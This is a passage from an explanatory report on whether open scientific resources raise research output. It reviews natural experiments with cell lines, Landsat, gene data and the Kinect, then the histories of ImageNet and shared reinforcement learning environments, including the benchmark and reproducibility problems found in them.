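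The gains went mainly to researchers with less money. Growth was faster at universities ranked between 50th and 200th in the world than at the top 50, and faster in poorer countries than in rich ones. The fixed-cost model predicts this pattern.

Newcomers also studied different places and topics. After 1995, papers by authors who had not used Landsat before covered 3,982 places that no Landsat study had covered, against 1,965 for papers with at least one established user. Outside the United States, newcomers worked on average 3,196 kilometres from the places they were first to study. Nagaraj and colleagues estimate that established users would have had to look 5,799 kilometres away to cover the same places. Newcomers' abstracts contained 2.49 previously unused words per paper, compared with 1.73 for established users, and the new words tended to cluster by topic. One cluster concerned a freshwater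 snail that spreads the disease schistosomiasis, which a researcher in China's Sichuan province had more reason to study than one in Maryland. These figures on places and topics are consistent with the causal result, but the study acknowledges that they are descriptive and do not share its causal design.

### Gene sequences and the Kinect

The mouse and satellite studies follow a restriction as it ends, while the economist Heidi Williams studied whether a restriction has lasting effects. Around 2000 a private company, Celera, raced the public Human Genome Project to sequence human genes. Celera let anyone view its sequences but prohibited redistribution and required commercial users to get a licence. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it too, which took two years at most. In a 2013 paper, Williams compared these genes with ones that the public project had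 sequenced first. She estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later scientific research and the development of diagnostic tests by 20% to 30%, and that the effect persisted after the restrictions ended.

The public project might have sequenced the most medically interesting genes first, leaving Celera with genes that would have attracted less work anyway. To address this, Williams also followed the same genes over time as they came out of Celera's control. Her result depends on the kind of restriction. In a later paper, she and Bhaven Sampat found that patents on human genes had, on average, no important effect on follow-on research. Celera had instead controlled its data by contract. Together, the two findings suggest that a legal right matters less than whether it stops people from using the material in practice.

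The Kinect case is the closest to machine learning. In November 2010 Microsoft released the Kinect, a games console accessory that tracked players' movements with a depth camera and cost about $150. Within days, hobbyists had published free software that let any computer read its signal. Laboratories could now buy a capable motion tracker for far less than they had paid. Florenta Teodoridis used this unexpected fall in cost as a natural experiment in a 2018 paper on how research teams combine expertise.

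She and Jeffrey Furman, who also studied the cell lines, returned to the case in 2020. They reported that after the Kinect appeared, researchers produced more ideas and moved further from their earlier topics, and that the effect was stronger among people who had not worked on motion sensing before. The design's strength is that nobody in the field had planned for the sensor. But researchers chose for themselves whether to use it, and those already looking for a new direction had the most reason to do so. The sensor was cheap, but it was a rival good that each laboratory had to buy, while the open software library that made it useful was free and non-rival. Because the two arrived almost together, their effects are hard to separate.

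### Citations to papers that share data or code

A much larger body of work compares papers that share their data or code with papers that do not. The samples are very large, and nearly all the studies find differences in the same direction. Colavizza, Cadwallader and Hrynaszkiewicz (2026), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Open Science Indicators on Citations*, analysed publications by researchers in France, and Joshi and Croft (2026), in *Open Science in Astrophysics*, sampled 53,194 astrophysics papers. The table shows their estimates alongside earlier ones that Colavizza and colleagues list.

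| Papers studied | Extra citations with shared data | Extra citations with shared code |
|---|---|---|
| French publications, 2020–2022 | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Astrophysics, 2021–2025 | 32% | 16% |
| Mostly PLOS journals, published 2024 | 4.3% | No significant difference |
| BMC and PLOS journals | 25% | Not estimated |
| Gene expression studies | 9% | Not estimated |

None of these studies examined a sudden change in access. Authors decided whether to share, and those who share may differ in ways that also bring citations, such as having more money, a better-known laboratory or a result they are proud of. Statistical controls can remove only recorded differences. The French analysis, for example, has no measure of the authors' previous success, which Colavizza and colleagues call its most significant limitation. Their estimate for shared software also rose from 6.5% to 13.5% when they added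 variables such as the discipline and the type of publication. In the astrophysics sample, only 337 papers linked to code on GitHub, and papers that shared code elsewhere counted as not sharing.

Colavizza and colleagues cite a review that found 22 studies of data sharing and citations and three of code sharing, and they write that none confirms a causal relationship. In the cell-line study, the papers whose materials later became available already had about twice as many citations before the change. If authors are even a fraction as selective about which data they share, that selectivity alone could produce every figure in the table.

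The two kinds of study also measure different things. Cells are hard to recreate, so access to them can determine whether a later experiment happens. Many shared datasets are never used again, so their average value could be small even if a few were extremely valuable.

Claims about machine learning also often lack a comparison group. *The miracle of the commons and the democratization of science*, an essay published by Elsevier, reports that papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, came from about 200 institutions in 2013 and about 1,300 in 2020. It credits open code, cloud computing and large datasets. All three must have helped, but funding and student numbers were also growing rapidly in those years, and without a comparison group the count can't separate these effects.

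The causal effect of a popular library is hard to study because most machine learning researchers can adopt it within a few years, leaving no comparison group. Cases where a resource helped with some problems but not others are more promising. The release of AlphaFold, a protein-structure model, is one such case in biology.

### Whether the gains grow with the size of the field

The natural experiments are good evidence that easier access increases follow-on research, and that newcomers to a material or dataset do much of the additional research. They cover different sciences, kinds of restriction and comparison groups, so their weaknesses are unlikely to have all happened to produce the same result. Access alone may not be enough, though. Nagaraj and colleagues mention recent work in the life sciences in which researchers also needed experience and resources to turn new inputs into publications.

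These natural experiments compare access with no access, so they don't show that returns increase. Testing that would require comparing the gain from opening similar resources in small and large fields, or following one field as it grows.

The cell-line study comes closest to showing a gain that grows. In the 2006 estimates, citations were only about 20% higher than expected soon after the move, but more than 100% higher ten years later. This could be a sign of compounding, but a slower decline in citations is a simpler explanation that fits as well. Suppose a paper would have had 10 citations a year without the move, falling to 6 after ten years, and the move keeps it at 12. The boost rises from 20% to 100% even though the paper's annual citations stay the same. Furman and Stern interpret their own result as research being forgotten more slowly because the materials are still available,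 which is a valuable and lasting effect but not a compounding one.

The three collections allow a rough test of whether gains grow with the size of the field. Biology was larger in the 1990s than in the early 1980s, so if they do, the collection that moved last should have gained the most. It gained the least, 55% compared with 128% and 182% for the other two. But only six papers were linked to that collection, and they had fewer years in which to benefit, so the comparison cannot rule out increasing returns.

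The Landsat results, if anything, suggest diminishing rather than increasing returns, because the gains were largest for people and places that earlier research had neglected. Another study of a well-studied glacier probably adds less than the first study of a river basin. Opening the data moved effort to where it added more, and this gain could shrink as researchers studied the neglected places.

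The strongest hint of compounding is that newcomers used the mice in research with new keywords and the satellite images to study new places, which can give others a starting point. Williams's result may also be a sign of compounding, because the restriction lasted two years at most but its effects lasted longer. Early work on a gene may make later work on it easier, so that genes that missed the early work fell behind. Alternatively, scientists may have settled on other genes and seen no reason to move back.

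Furman and Stern give one example of compounding in the full sense. In the late 1960s Thomas Brock discovered a heat-loving microbe, *Thermus aquaticus*, in the hot springs of Yellowstone, and ATCC kept samples although nobody had a use for them. More than fifteen years later, Kary Mullis and his colleagues at the company Cetus needed a material that could survive repeated heating and cooling to make copying DNA practical, and they found it in the collection. Laboratories everywhere then used the resulting method, the polymerase chain reaction, to do other research faster. Citation counts cannot show how often this happens, because a citation to the Yellowstone paper counts the same whether or not it led to a new tool.

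## ImageNet and the deep learning turn in computer vision

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her students began publishing in 2009. In 2012, a neural network trained on part of the collection beat every rival method at recognising objects. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units whose connections adjust as it processes examples. Within two years, all the leading entrants in the field's main contest used neural networks. Training networks with many layers is called deep learning, and many people date its rise to the 2012 result.

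Unlike the cell lines and satellite images, ImageNet has no comparison group, because every laboratory could download it at the same time. Evidence about its effect comes from contest records, participants' accounts, and later experiments that retested the winning models on new photographs.

### How Li's team built the dataset

When Li began work at Princeton in 2007, most computer vision researchers were improving algorithms and testing them on small datasets. The most popular object recognition dataset covered only twenty kinds of object, as Li and Krishna recall in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* (2022). Li had already made a broader one, Caltech 101, by checking about 9,000 images herself over a few months. Algorithms did better when trained on it, and other researchers had started using it to compare their scores. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom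 caught almost everyone by surprise*, which draws on her memoir, she then set out to cover every kind of object that people commonly encounter.

Her categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, with "husky" under "dog" and "dog" under "mammal". The team kept about 22,000 nouns for countable things and collected candidate photographs from image search engines. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) that an engine returned at most about a thousand pictures per query. The team therefore added words from the broader category, searching for "whippet dog" as well as "whippet", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

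People then had to check every picture, which Li and her student Jia Deng calculated would take Princeton undergraduates more than 18 years. Using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut this to two years. About 50,000 workers in 167 countries were each shown a definition and a set of pictures, and marked the ones that showed the object. At three people per picture, 14 million pictures required 42 million judgements, or about 840 per worker. Harder categories needed more votes. Confirming that a cat was Burmese might take five people, far more than confirming that it was a cat.

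One laboratory paid for work that benefited the whole field, and economists expect too little of such work to be done. A mentor warned Li not to leap so far ahead of her field, and she later wrote that her group spent two years "on the knife-edge of our finances". The conference that accepted the paper in 2009 gave it a poster but no talk. ImageNet's first release had more than 3 million images in over 5,000 categories, and by August 2014 the collection had grown to 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories.

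### The yearly contest

To draw attention to the dataset, Li's team ran an annual contest from 2010 to 2017, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC). Its main task, image classification, used 1,000 of ImageNet's categories. Every team received the same 1.2 million or so labelled training images, along with 50,000 labelled validation images for checking progress. The teams then ran their programs on 100,000 test images (150,000 in the first year) and submitted the results to a server for scoring. The organisers kept the test labels secret so that nobody could train a program on them.

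Labelling every object in more than a million photographs would have cost too much, so each image has one label even if it shows several things. A photograph of a strawberry beside an apple might be labelled "strawberry", and a program that answers "apple" has not really made a mistake. The organisers therefore let programs name five categories for each image, so a program that lists both apple and strawberry gets this one right. The top-5 error is the percentage of test images for which none of the five guesses matches the label.

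Allowing five guesses does not entirely remove the problem. In an example from Freiesleben and Zezulka, a program shown a dog sitting in a street might reasonably name two kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, and would still be marked wrong if the label were a fourth breed. In the early contests, however, the organisers also scored the first guess alone and found that the teams finished in the same order.

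| Year | Winner | Method | Top-5 error | Cut in error from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | Hand-designed features | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | Hand-designed features | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | Convolutional network | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Convolutional network | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Convolutional network | 6.7% | 43% |
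| 2015 | ResNet | Convolutional network | 3.57% | 47% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | Convolutional network | 2.99% | 16% |
| 2017 | SENet | Convolutional network | 2.25% | 25% |

The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues and cover entries that used only the supplied training data. Those for 2015 and 2017 come from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the 2016 figure comes from the organisers' results. Li and Krishna put the best accuracy at the end of the contest at 97.3%, which implies a slightly higher final error of 2.7%. The organisers replaced some categories in 2011 and 2012, so the first three years are only roughly comparable. A trained person has an error rate of about 5% on the task, and the winning entry first beat that rate in 2015.

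Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto. The runner-up in 2012, from the University of Tokyo, had an error rate of 26.2%, so AlexNet got about 9,800 more of the 100,000 test images right. A version trained on additional ImageNet pictures had an error rate of 15.3%, the figure people often quote. That version made roughly 41% fewer errors than the runner-up. Li and Krishna write that AlexNet's accuracy was 41% higher, but it was 84.7%, against 73.8% for the runner-up.

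### What later researchers gained

AlexNet was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image. It learned these filters from examples, whereas earlier methods relied on features that people designed. Yann LeCun had built convolutional networks in the 1990s to read handwritten cheques, but one he described in 1998 had 60,000 parameters, and AlexNet had 60 million. A network that large can memorise a small dataset without learning anything useful about new pictures. ILSVRC had 1,431,167 images in 2012, while PASCAL VOC, the contest on which Li's team modelled it, had 21,738.

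An experiment in object detection, a related task in which a program must find and name every object in a picture, separated the effect of more data from that of better methods. The organisers enlarged the training set between 2013 and 2014. Russakovsky and colleagues report that a program from the University of Amsterdam scored 22.6 out of 100 when trained on the 2013 data and 26.3 when trained on the 2014 data, with no other change. The same team's improved 2014 method scored 32.0 with the 2014 data. More data therefore added 3.7 points and the better method added 5.7. The 2014 set was only modestly larger, so the 3.7-point gain probably understates how much a million images helped AlexNet.

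The contest also gave doubters a result that was hard to dismiss. Li had not built ImageNet with neural networks in mind, and she recalls that most people in the field, herself included, saw them as a "dusty artifact". When Krizhevsky presented AlexNet in Florence in October 2012, LeCun called it an unequivocal turning point. He had believed in the method for decades, so the behaviour of other teams is better evidence of a turning point. In 2013 the vast majority of entries used convolutional networks, and in 2014 almost all of them did. Li and Krishna surely exaggerate when they claim that within a year almost every AI paper was about neural networks, but the contest's records show a shift nearly as fast among its entrants.

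These teams could start from one another's work. Clarifai, the 2013 winner, trained its networks with dropout, a technique from AlexNet that switches off random units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. The Oxford team that won the 2014 contest for locating objects built its entry on Caffe, an open-source library by Yangqing Jia, who had entered the 2013 contest.

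Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found that this openness was unusual when they retested about a decade of models for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They could run published code for every deep network, and they used published weights wherever they could. For Fisher vectors, the strongest approach before 2012, they found no public code that matched the contest scores, and their own version had a top-5 accuracy 17% lower than the published one. They may have picked networks partly because the code was available, but they couldn't reproduce the best Fisher vector methods even though such methods had done well in every contest from 2010 to 2014.

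The most widely used product of ImageNet may be the weights of networks trained on it. These networks have already learned to detect edges, textures and shapes, so a researcher with a small dataset can start from their weights and adjust them, a method called transfer learning. Libraries such as PyTorch make the weights easy to download. Li and Krishna wrote in 2022 that almost every computer vision method used models pretrained on ImageNet.

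Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) report in *ImageNot* that their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images in ten classes, took about 40 GPU-hours when they trained the networks from scratch, about 8 when they started from ImageNet weights, and about 4 when they retrained only the last layer. The settings differed between the runs, so the comparison is rough.

ImageNet helps less with images that differ from those it contains. Li and Krishna single out medical imaging, because ImageNet has no images of tumours and few people have the expertise to label them. Privacy rules also make it impossible to send scans to Mechanical Turk.

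### Retesting the winners on new pictures

For years, researchers tuned their networks against the same 50,000 validation images, so some of the apparent progress could have come from fitting those images. Recht and colleagues checked this by building a new test set of 10,000 images in the same way. They took photographs uploaded in a similar period to Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied much of the original data, and gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same instructions. The table shows how often each model's top prediction was correct.

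| Model | Original images | New images | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| Best model in the study | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Every model did worse on the new images, but the ranking hardly changed. From AlexNet to the best model, accuracy rose by 26.4 percentage points on the old images and by 28.2 on the new ones. If researchers had only fitted their models to the old images, the gain on the new ones would have been smaller. Across all the models they tested, Recht and colleagues found that each point of improvement on the old images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones. Reusing the old test had therefore not undone the progress, although Recht and colleagues could not rule out an effect that lowered every model's score equally.

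They attribute the fall in accuracy mainly to the difficulty of the new pictures. At least ten workers judged each candidate picture, and the share who selected it roughly measures how easy the picture is. When the researchers instead used the pictures workers selected most often, average accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original images. The choice between correctly labelled sets of pictures could thus change accuracy by 14 points, more than the gap between the weakest and strongest networks after AlexNet.

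In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found a flaw in the matching. Because each picture had so few votes, some hard ones looked as easy as the originals by luck, which made the new test harder than its makers intended. After correcting for this, they could not explain 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point average fall. The original scores therefore exaggerated the networks' accuracy by much less than the first result suggested.

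Errors in the labels are harder to fix. Russakovsky and colleagues had checked 1,500 test images and found only five wrong labels. Later reviewers found many more problems, partly because they considered whether another category fitted better, while the Mechanical Turk workers had only been asked to confirm that an object was present. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, compared four earlier reviews of the validation images. Of these images, 57.2% had been checked in more than one review, but the reviewers agreed on labels for only 33% of the full set. Where they agreed, nearly 94% of the original labels were right.

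Kisel and colleagues also estimate that 15% to 21% of the validation images show objects from several categories. They describe a "tiger cat" category that includes actual tigers, and separate categories for laptops and notebooks. The validation images for "canoe" show only kayaks, and 34 of the 50 for "planetarium" show the same building in Buenos Aires.

These faults hardly matter when comparing AlexNet with a method that makes ten points more errors, but they matter a great deal near the top of the leaderboard. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected new labels for the validation images and found that several models' predictions matched them more often than the original labels did, so a model can be marked wrong for a correct answer. The paper also found that gains on the old labels had become less predictive of gains on the new ones, and concluded that the old labels might be nearing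 the end of their usefulness. The contest's early progress holds up under all these checks, but a later gain of a fraction of a point may mean very little.

### Whether it would have happened without ImageNet

AlexNet also depended on hardware and ideas developed independently of ImageNet. Its learning method dated from the 1980s. In 2006 the chip company Nvidia released CUDA, which let programmers use its graphics cards for other calculations. Krizhevsky and Sutskever trained AlexNet on two such cards, hundreds of times faster than on an ordinary processor. Hinton's group had also used CUDA in 2009 to train a speech recognition network, with results that surprised Hinton. Neural networks were already improving in another field without ImageNet, and they would probably have improved in vision eventually.

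Most participants' accounts credit the combination of neural networks, big data and GPU computing, which Li said in 2024 had come together for the first time. Russakovsky and colleagues give the same three ingredients. *Academic competitions* (2023), a survey of scientific contests, calls ILSVRC a catalyst and a solid test bed, but does not treat the challenge itself as the cause of the advances. Li and Krishna give it more credit, describing a "domino effect" in which deeper networks did better but needed more computing, which led to more efficient designs. They helped to create what they are assessing, though the succession of winners fits their account.

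Judging by the other datasets available, a delay of a few years in computer vision's turn to deep learning seems more likely without ImageNet than a delay of decades. In 2012 there was no good substitute. TinyImages had 80 million pictures, but they measured only 32 by 32 pixels and nobody had checked the labels. LotusHill had detailed annotations of 636,748 images and video frames, but it was not free. In 2014 Microsoft and its academic partners released COCO, with more than 328,000 images and 2.5 million outlined objects. COCO's creators could learn from ImageNet, however, so its release date is not independent evidence of when a substitute would have appeared.

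Salaudeen and Hardt tested whether the same model designs would have won on a different dataset. They built ImageNot, which has 1,000 categories with 1,000 pictures each, like the contest data, but was designed to differ in almost everything else. They excluded ImageNet's categories and used captions, not human labellers, to choose pictures from a huge collection taken from the web. They then trained nine well-known designs, from AlexNet to recent ones, from scratch on ImageNot. To avoid steering the results towards the known order, they fixed the amount of tuning for each design in advance.

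ImageNot's noisier labels lowered accuracy. The best model reached about 60%, compared with about 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in the same order. Their improvements relative to AlexNet also matched almost exactly across the two datasets, with a correlation of 0.99 and a slope of 1.01. Another large and varied dataset could therefore have replaced ImageNet for ranking models. However, networks pretrained on ImageNet transferred to CIFAR-10 more successfully than those pretrained on ImageNot.

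The experiment is limited because all nine designs became famous in a field that judged designs by ImageNet scores. A design that would have done well on ImageNot but badly on ImageNet would probably have been abandoned and so left out of the test. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) avoids this problem by sampling 500 convolutional designs at random and training each on several datasets. Designs that did well on ImageNet also tended to do well on a set of insect pictures, but they tended to do badly on a set of power-line pictures. ImageNet rankings may therefore carry over to large collections of everyday objects but not to narrow, specialised ones.

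Donoho's point about equal investment in other methods leaves open whether one of them could have won the same contest. The results after 2012 cannot settle this, because nearly everyone had switched to neural networks by then. The first three contests are a fairer test, and their results favour neural networks. Specialists in hand-designed features had the same data, and the Amsterdam team even used a GPU in 2011, yet the best of their entries in 2012 had an error of 26.2%, no better than the previous year's winner. That does not rule out a method that nobody entered. Vision transformers, which are more recent neural networks that replace the sliding filters, have also outscored older convolutional networks such as ResNet on ImageNet, so the dataset did not tie the field to the kind of neural network that first succeeded on it.

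### Increasing returns in a single case

The number of teams entering the ImageNet contest rose from six in 2012 to 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014, although some of the later teams entered only the new detection task. Later teams also built on earlier entries, as Clarifai did by using dropout. One would expect both the growth in entries and the reuse of earlier methods if returns were increasing.

Output per unit of effort is harder to judge. The winner cut the previous year's error by 36% in 2012 and by 43% in 2014, when six times as many teams took part as in 2012. By this crude measure, each team added less in 2014. The measure counts only the best score and ignores team size, and the 2012 result also drew on decades of earlier work on neural networks. After 2015 the yearly cuts shrank as the error approached the minimum set by ambiguous labels, and by the time the contest ended, its main test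 left little room for improvement.

The first two contests had the data and the leaderboard but came before the turn to deep learning. In 2011 the winning error fell by only 9%, fewer teams entered than in 2010, and Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right. The dataset alone gave every team a one-off saving in labelling work. Any compounding came later, when people published networks, code and weights that others could improve. We cannot tell from one case how much of that acceleration came from sharing and how much from the GPUs that arrived at the same time.

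ImageNet's success also made it hard to change. Kisel and colleagues point out that replacing the planetarium pictures would be simple but would make old and new scores incomparable. After concerns arose about the people in the photographs, the ImageNet team considered withdrawing the dataset. Olga Russakovsky, a member of the team, said in the Communications of the ACM article *Competition Makes Big Datasets the Winners* that withdrawing it would have been nearly impossible with so many users. The team blurred faces instead.

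Communications of the ACM reports that dataset makers routinely advertise their products as the ImageNet of some other field, but few of the thousands of public datasets are widely used.

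## Shared environments in reinforcement learning

At each step, a reinforcement learning program, or agent, observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. It tries to maximize the total reward. A dataset is a poor substitute for this experience because what the agent sees next depends on what it has just done. A photograph stays the same however a program labels it, but a recording of a driver turning left doesn't show what would have happened after a right turn. Researchers therefore need a simulator that can calculate the result of any action, fast enough for millions of attempts.

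Reinforcement learning environments are harder to share than image datasets. The Farama Foundation (2022), a non-profit that maintains reinforcement learning software, points out that image classification code will mostly run on any large enough set of labelled images. An environment has to run on the user's operating system and processor, work with current versions of other software, and connect to the learning code. The history of these environments therefore shows what happens when a field has to pay for a shared resource, or when its maker stops maintaining it.

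### Atari games, simulated robots and a common interface

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) connects a learning program to Stella, a free emulator of the Atari 2600, a games console from 1977. The agent receives the screen image and can send 18 joystick actions, and its reward is usually the change in score. The emulator runs at up to 6,000 frames a second, 100 times the console's speed. Researchers later settled on 200 million frames per game as the usual length of training. A person would need about 38 days of nonstop play to reach that total. The emulator needs about nine hours, although learning from the frames takes much longer.

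The games also came from commercial designers, so researchers could not shape the tasks to suit their own methods. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their agents on five games and then tested them on 50 others.

MuJoCo, which Emanuel Todorov, Tom Erez and Yuval Tassa presented in 2012, simulates jointed bodies and their contact with the ground and other objects. It let researchers drop a simulated robot thousands of times without buying or repairing a real one. Its best-known tasks include Hopper, a single leg that must hop forwards, and HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner. Unlike the free Atari software, MuJoCo required a paid licence.

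OpenAI Gym put both collections, along with board games and small control problems, behind one set of commands. Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016), in *OpenAI Gym*, show how an agent uses it, and their example shortens to this:

```
observation = env.reset()
done = False
while not done:
    action = agent.act(observation)
    observation, reward, done, info = env.step(action)
```

The first command starts a new attempt, or episode. Each call to `step` carries out one action and returns the new observation, the reward and a flag that marks the end of the episode. These lines are the same whether the environment is a game or a robot. Gym deliberately leaves the design of the agent to the user.

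A common interface is worth more than any single environment because it saves work on every pairing of an algorithm with an environment. If each pairing needed its own code, ten algorithms and 50 environments would require 500 pieces of connecting code. With a common interface they require 60, one for each algorithm and each environment. An eleventh algorithm needs only one more piece to run on all 50 environments, and if the collection grows to 100, that same piece covers twice as many. This is a form of increasing returns, although researchers probably learn less from the hundredth environment than from the first few.

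Later projects reused Gym's interface. *QuadSim* (2022) wrapped a simulated four-rotor drone in Gym's functions so that existing algorithms could control it. Andersen and Goodwin (2022) wrote *CaiRL*, a faster drop-in replacement for Gym in another programming language, so users could speed up their experiments without rewriting their agents. *Unified Distributed Environment* (2022) credits Gym with removing the effort of integrating each new environment, but notes that it supported only one agent at a time. PettingZoo, a library that 13 contributors built over a year and released in late 2020, covers tasks with several agents.

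### DQN and the spread of a few tasks

In 2013 researchers at DeepMind trained a convolutional network, the kind of model that had just won the ImageNet contest, to play Atari games from the screen image. They published a fuller version, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), in 2015. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, call DQN the first algorithm to reach human-level control in a large fraction of the games. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, thinks DQN was probably the point when interest spread beyond universities.

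*A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls the Atari environment arguably the initial driver of the field, and *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) names Atari and MuJoCo as a major driver of progress. But the 2018 paper also reports more than 10,000 reinforcement learning papers a year for the previous six years, a rough count from Google Scholar searches, so the number was already that high when the Atari environment appeared. The count is not evidence that shared environments created the interest in reinforcement learning, though they may well have directed it.

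Once many papers had reported Atari scores, later researchers had little choice but to test on Atari too, a form of lock-in that held whether or not a better test was available. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that most publications since the Atari environment's release had used it, so using it was crucial for comparison.

Gym spread even further. By October 2022 it had more than 43 million installations, 4,500 citations and 32,000 dependent projects on GitHub, according to the Farama Foundation. The installation count includes automatic reinstallations by testing systems, so it greatly exceeds the number of users. The number of dependent projects is better evidence that people built on the library.

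### Why the same task did not give comparable results

The common interface did not make scores comparable. Training an agent involves chance, both in the network's starting weights and in the agent's exploratory moves, and a number called the random seed determines these random choices. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained one algorithm, TRPO, ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings and different seeds. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). One split on one task doesn't show how often this happens, but a reader who saw the two curves in separate papers would have concluded that one method was better. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds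 or fewer.

The choice of implementation affected results even more than the random seed. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same network size and got average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205. Whether a new method beat TRPO could therefore depend on which implementation its inventors used for comparison. The ranking of algorithms could also depend on the task. Another algorithm, DDPG, scored 5,037 to TRPO's 1,255 on HalfCheetah, but 1,632 to TRPO's 2,965 on Hopper.

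Henderson and colleagues recommended running more random seeds, testing differences for significance, and publishing all settings and code. They also advised researchers to check that their implementation of an older method matches its original scores before claiming to beat it.

Machado and colleagues found that researchers trained and evaluated agents on Atari games in different ways. Some ended a training episode when the player lost a life, while others waited for the game to end. Some reported an agent's best score during training and others its final one. Some tuned settings separately for each game, which defeats the purpose of testing general ability. Researchers often compared scores from different procedures anyway, because rerunning older methods took a lot of computation.

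The console also has no source of randomness, so the same joystick moves always produce the same game. To show the consequences, Machado and colleagues tested the Brute, a program that searches for a good sequence of moves and replays it. The Brute had outscored the best learning method on 45 of 55 games in an earlier evaluation. They then introduced "sticky actions", which give the emulator a 25% chance at each frame of repeating the previous action instead of the agent's new one.

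| Game | The Brute, original | The Brute, sticky actions | DQN, original | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |

Sticky actions made the Brute's scores collapse but barely changed DQN's, so they penalised memorising without making the games much harder for agents that respond to the screen. Machado and colleagues added them to a new version of the environment. They also proposed that everyone report the average of the last 100 training episodes at fixed points, and published their full learning curves so others could compare results without repeating the runs.

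Researchers adopted these remedies unevenly. Machado and colleagues advised ending episodes only when the game is over. Castro found in 2025 that, among popular libraries, Dopamine and Gymnasium followed this advice by default, while CleanRL and StableBaselines3 ended episodes at each lost life, so people who thought they were using the same benchmark could be running different tasks. He showed that this one setting can change DQN's scores substantially.

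### The cost of a reliable comparison

Bellemare and colleagues averaged results over 30 trials per method in 2012. After DQN, whose network took far longer to train, five runs or fewer became common. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran five well-known algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a benchmark that needs less computation and allows an agent only two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. They then drew small groups of runs from each 100 to measure how much a published score would vary by chance.

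Scores varied enough between runs to reverse the rankings of algorithms. The median score across games, the usual summary, took about 50 to 100 runs to stabilize, but most papers had used three or five. One algorithm, CURL, had appeared better than an older one, DER, partly because the CURL paper reported the maximum score instead of the score at the end of training. When both were evaluated the same way, DER did better.

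Agarwal and colleagues did not expect researchers to do 100 runs, since even five runs on the full set of Atari games take more than 1,000 GPU-days. They proposed ways to get more information from a few runs. Their interquartile mean discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. For invented scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 20 on eight games, the ordinary mean is 2.8, almost entirely because of one game, while the interquartile mean is 0.35. They also recommended reporting a range of plausible values, calculated by resampling the runs many times. They released the code as a free library, *rliable*, which repaired some of the damage from careless use of shared benchmarks.

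Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, doubt that better statistics can make comparisons based on a handful of runs reliable. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 simple tasks to closely approximate the true scores, then checked how often ranges calculated from small samples contained the true value. When every task counted equally, the ranges became reliable only at around 100 runs per pairing of algorithm and task. That many runs would take at least 20 to 50 times as much computation as a typical influential paper uses. On the full Atari set, 100 runs of one method would take about 20,000 GPU-days, or 55 years on a single card. The 14 tasks were small, and a very large difference between two methods would show up with fewer runs. Still, Agarwal and colleagues themselves found that ranges based on three runs were too narrow, so the disagreement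 is mostly about whether five or ten runs are enough.

In the fixed-cost model, shared environments removed much of the cost of starting but not the cost of producing each result, which rises with careful comparison. Jordan and colleagues surveyed reinforcement learning papers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference and found that 91% of those with experiments compared performance, while about 35% ran controlled experiments to find out how an algorithm works. They want more of these controlled experiments, partly because researchers on any budget can use them to answer some useful question.

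Recent critics also question what the popular tasks measure. *RobocupGym* (2024) objects that Atari episodes all start almost identically, so agents do not have to generalise much, and that training on 57 games takes too many resources. It describes a trend of rewriting environments to run on GPUs, which makes experiments far faster. Castro reports that many researchers now see Atari as saturated, and finds that the comparison between DQN and a later method, Rainbow, can change dramatically depending on which games are included. He would keep Atari as a tool for studying why agents succeed. Few people need an agent that plays old video games better, and he thinks most real-world uses of reinforcement learning still require a team of specialists.

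### What happened when MuJoCo became free

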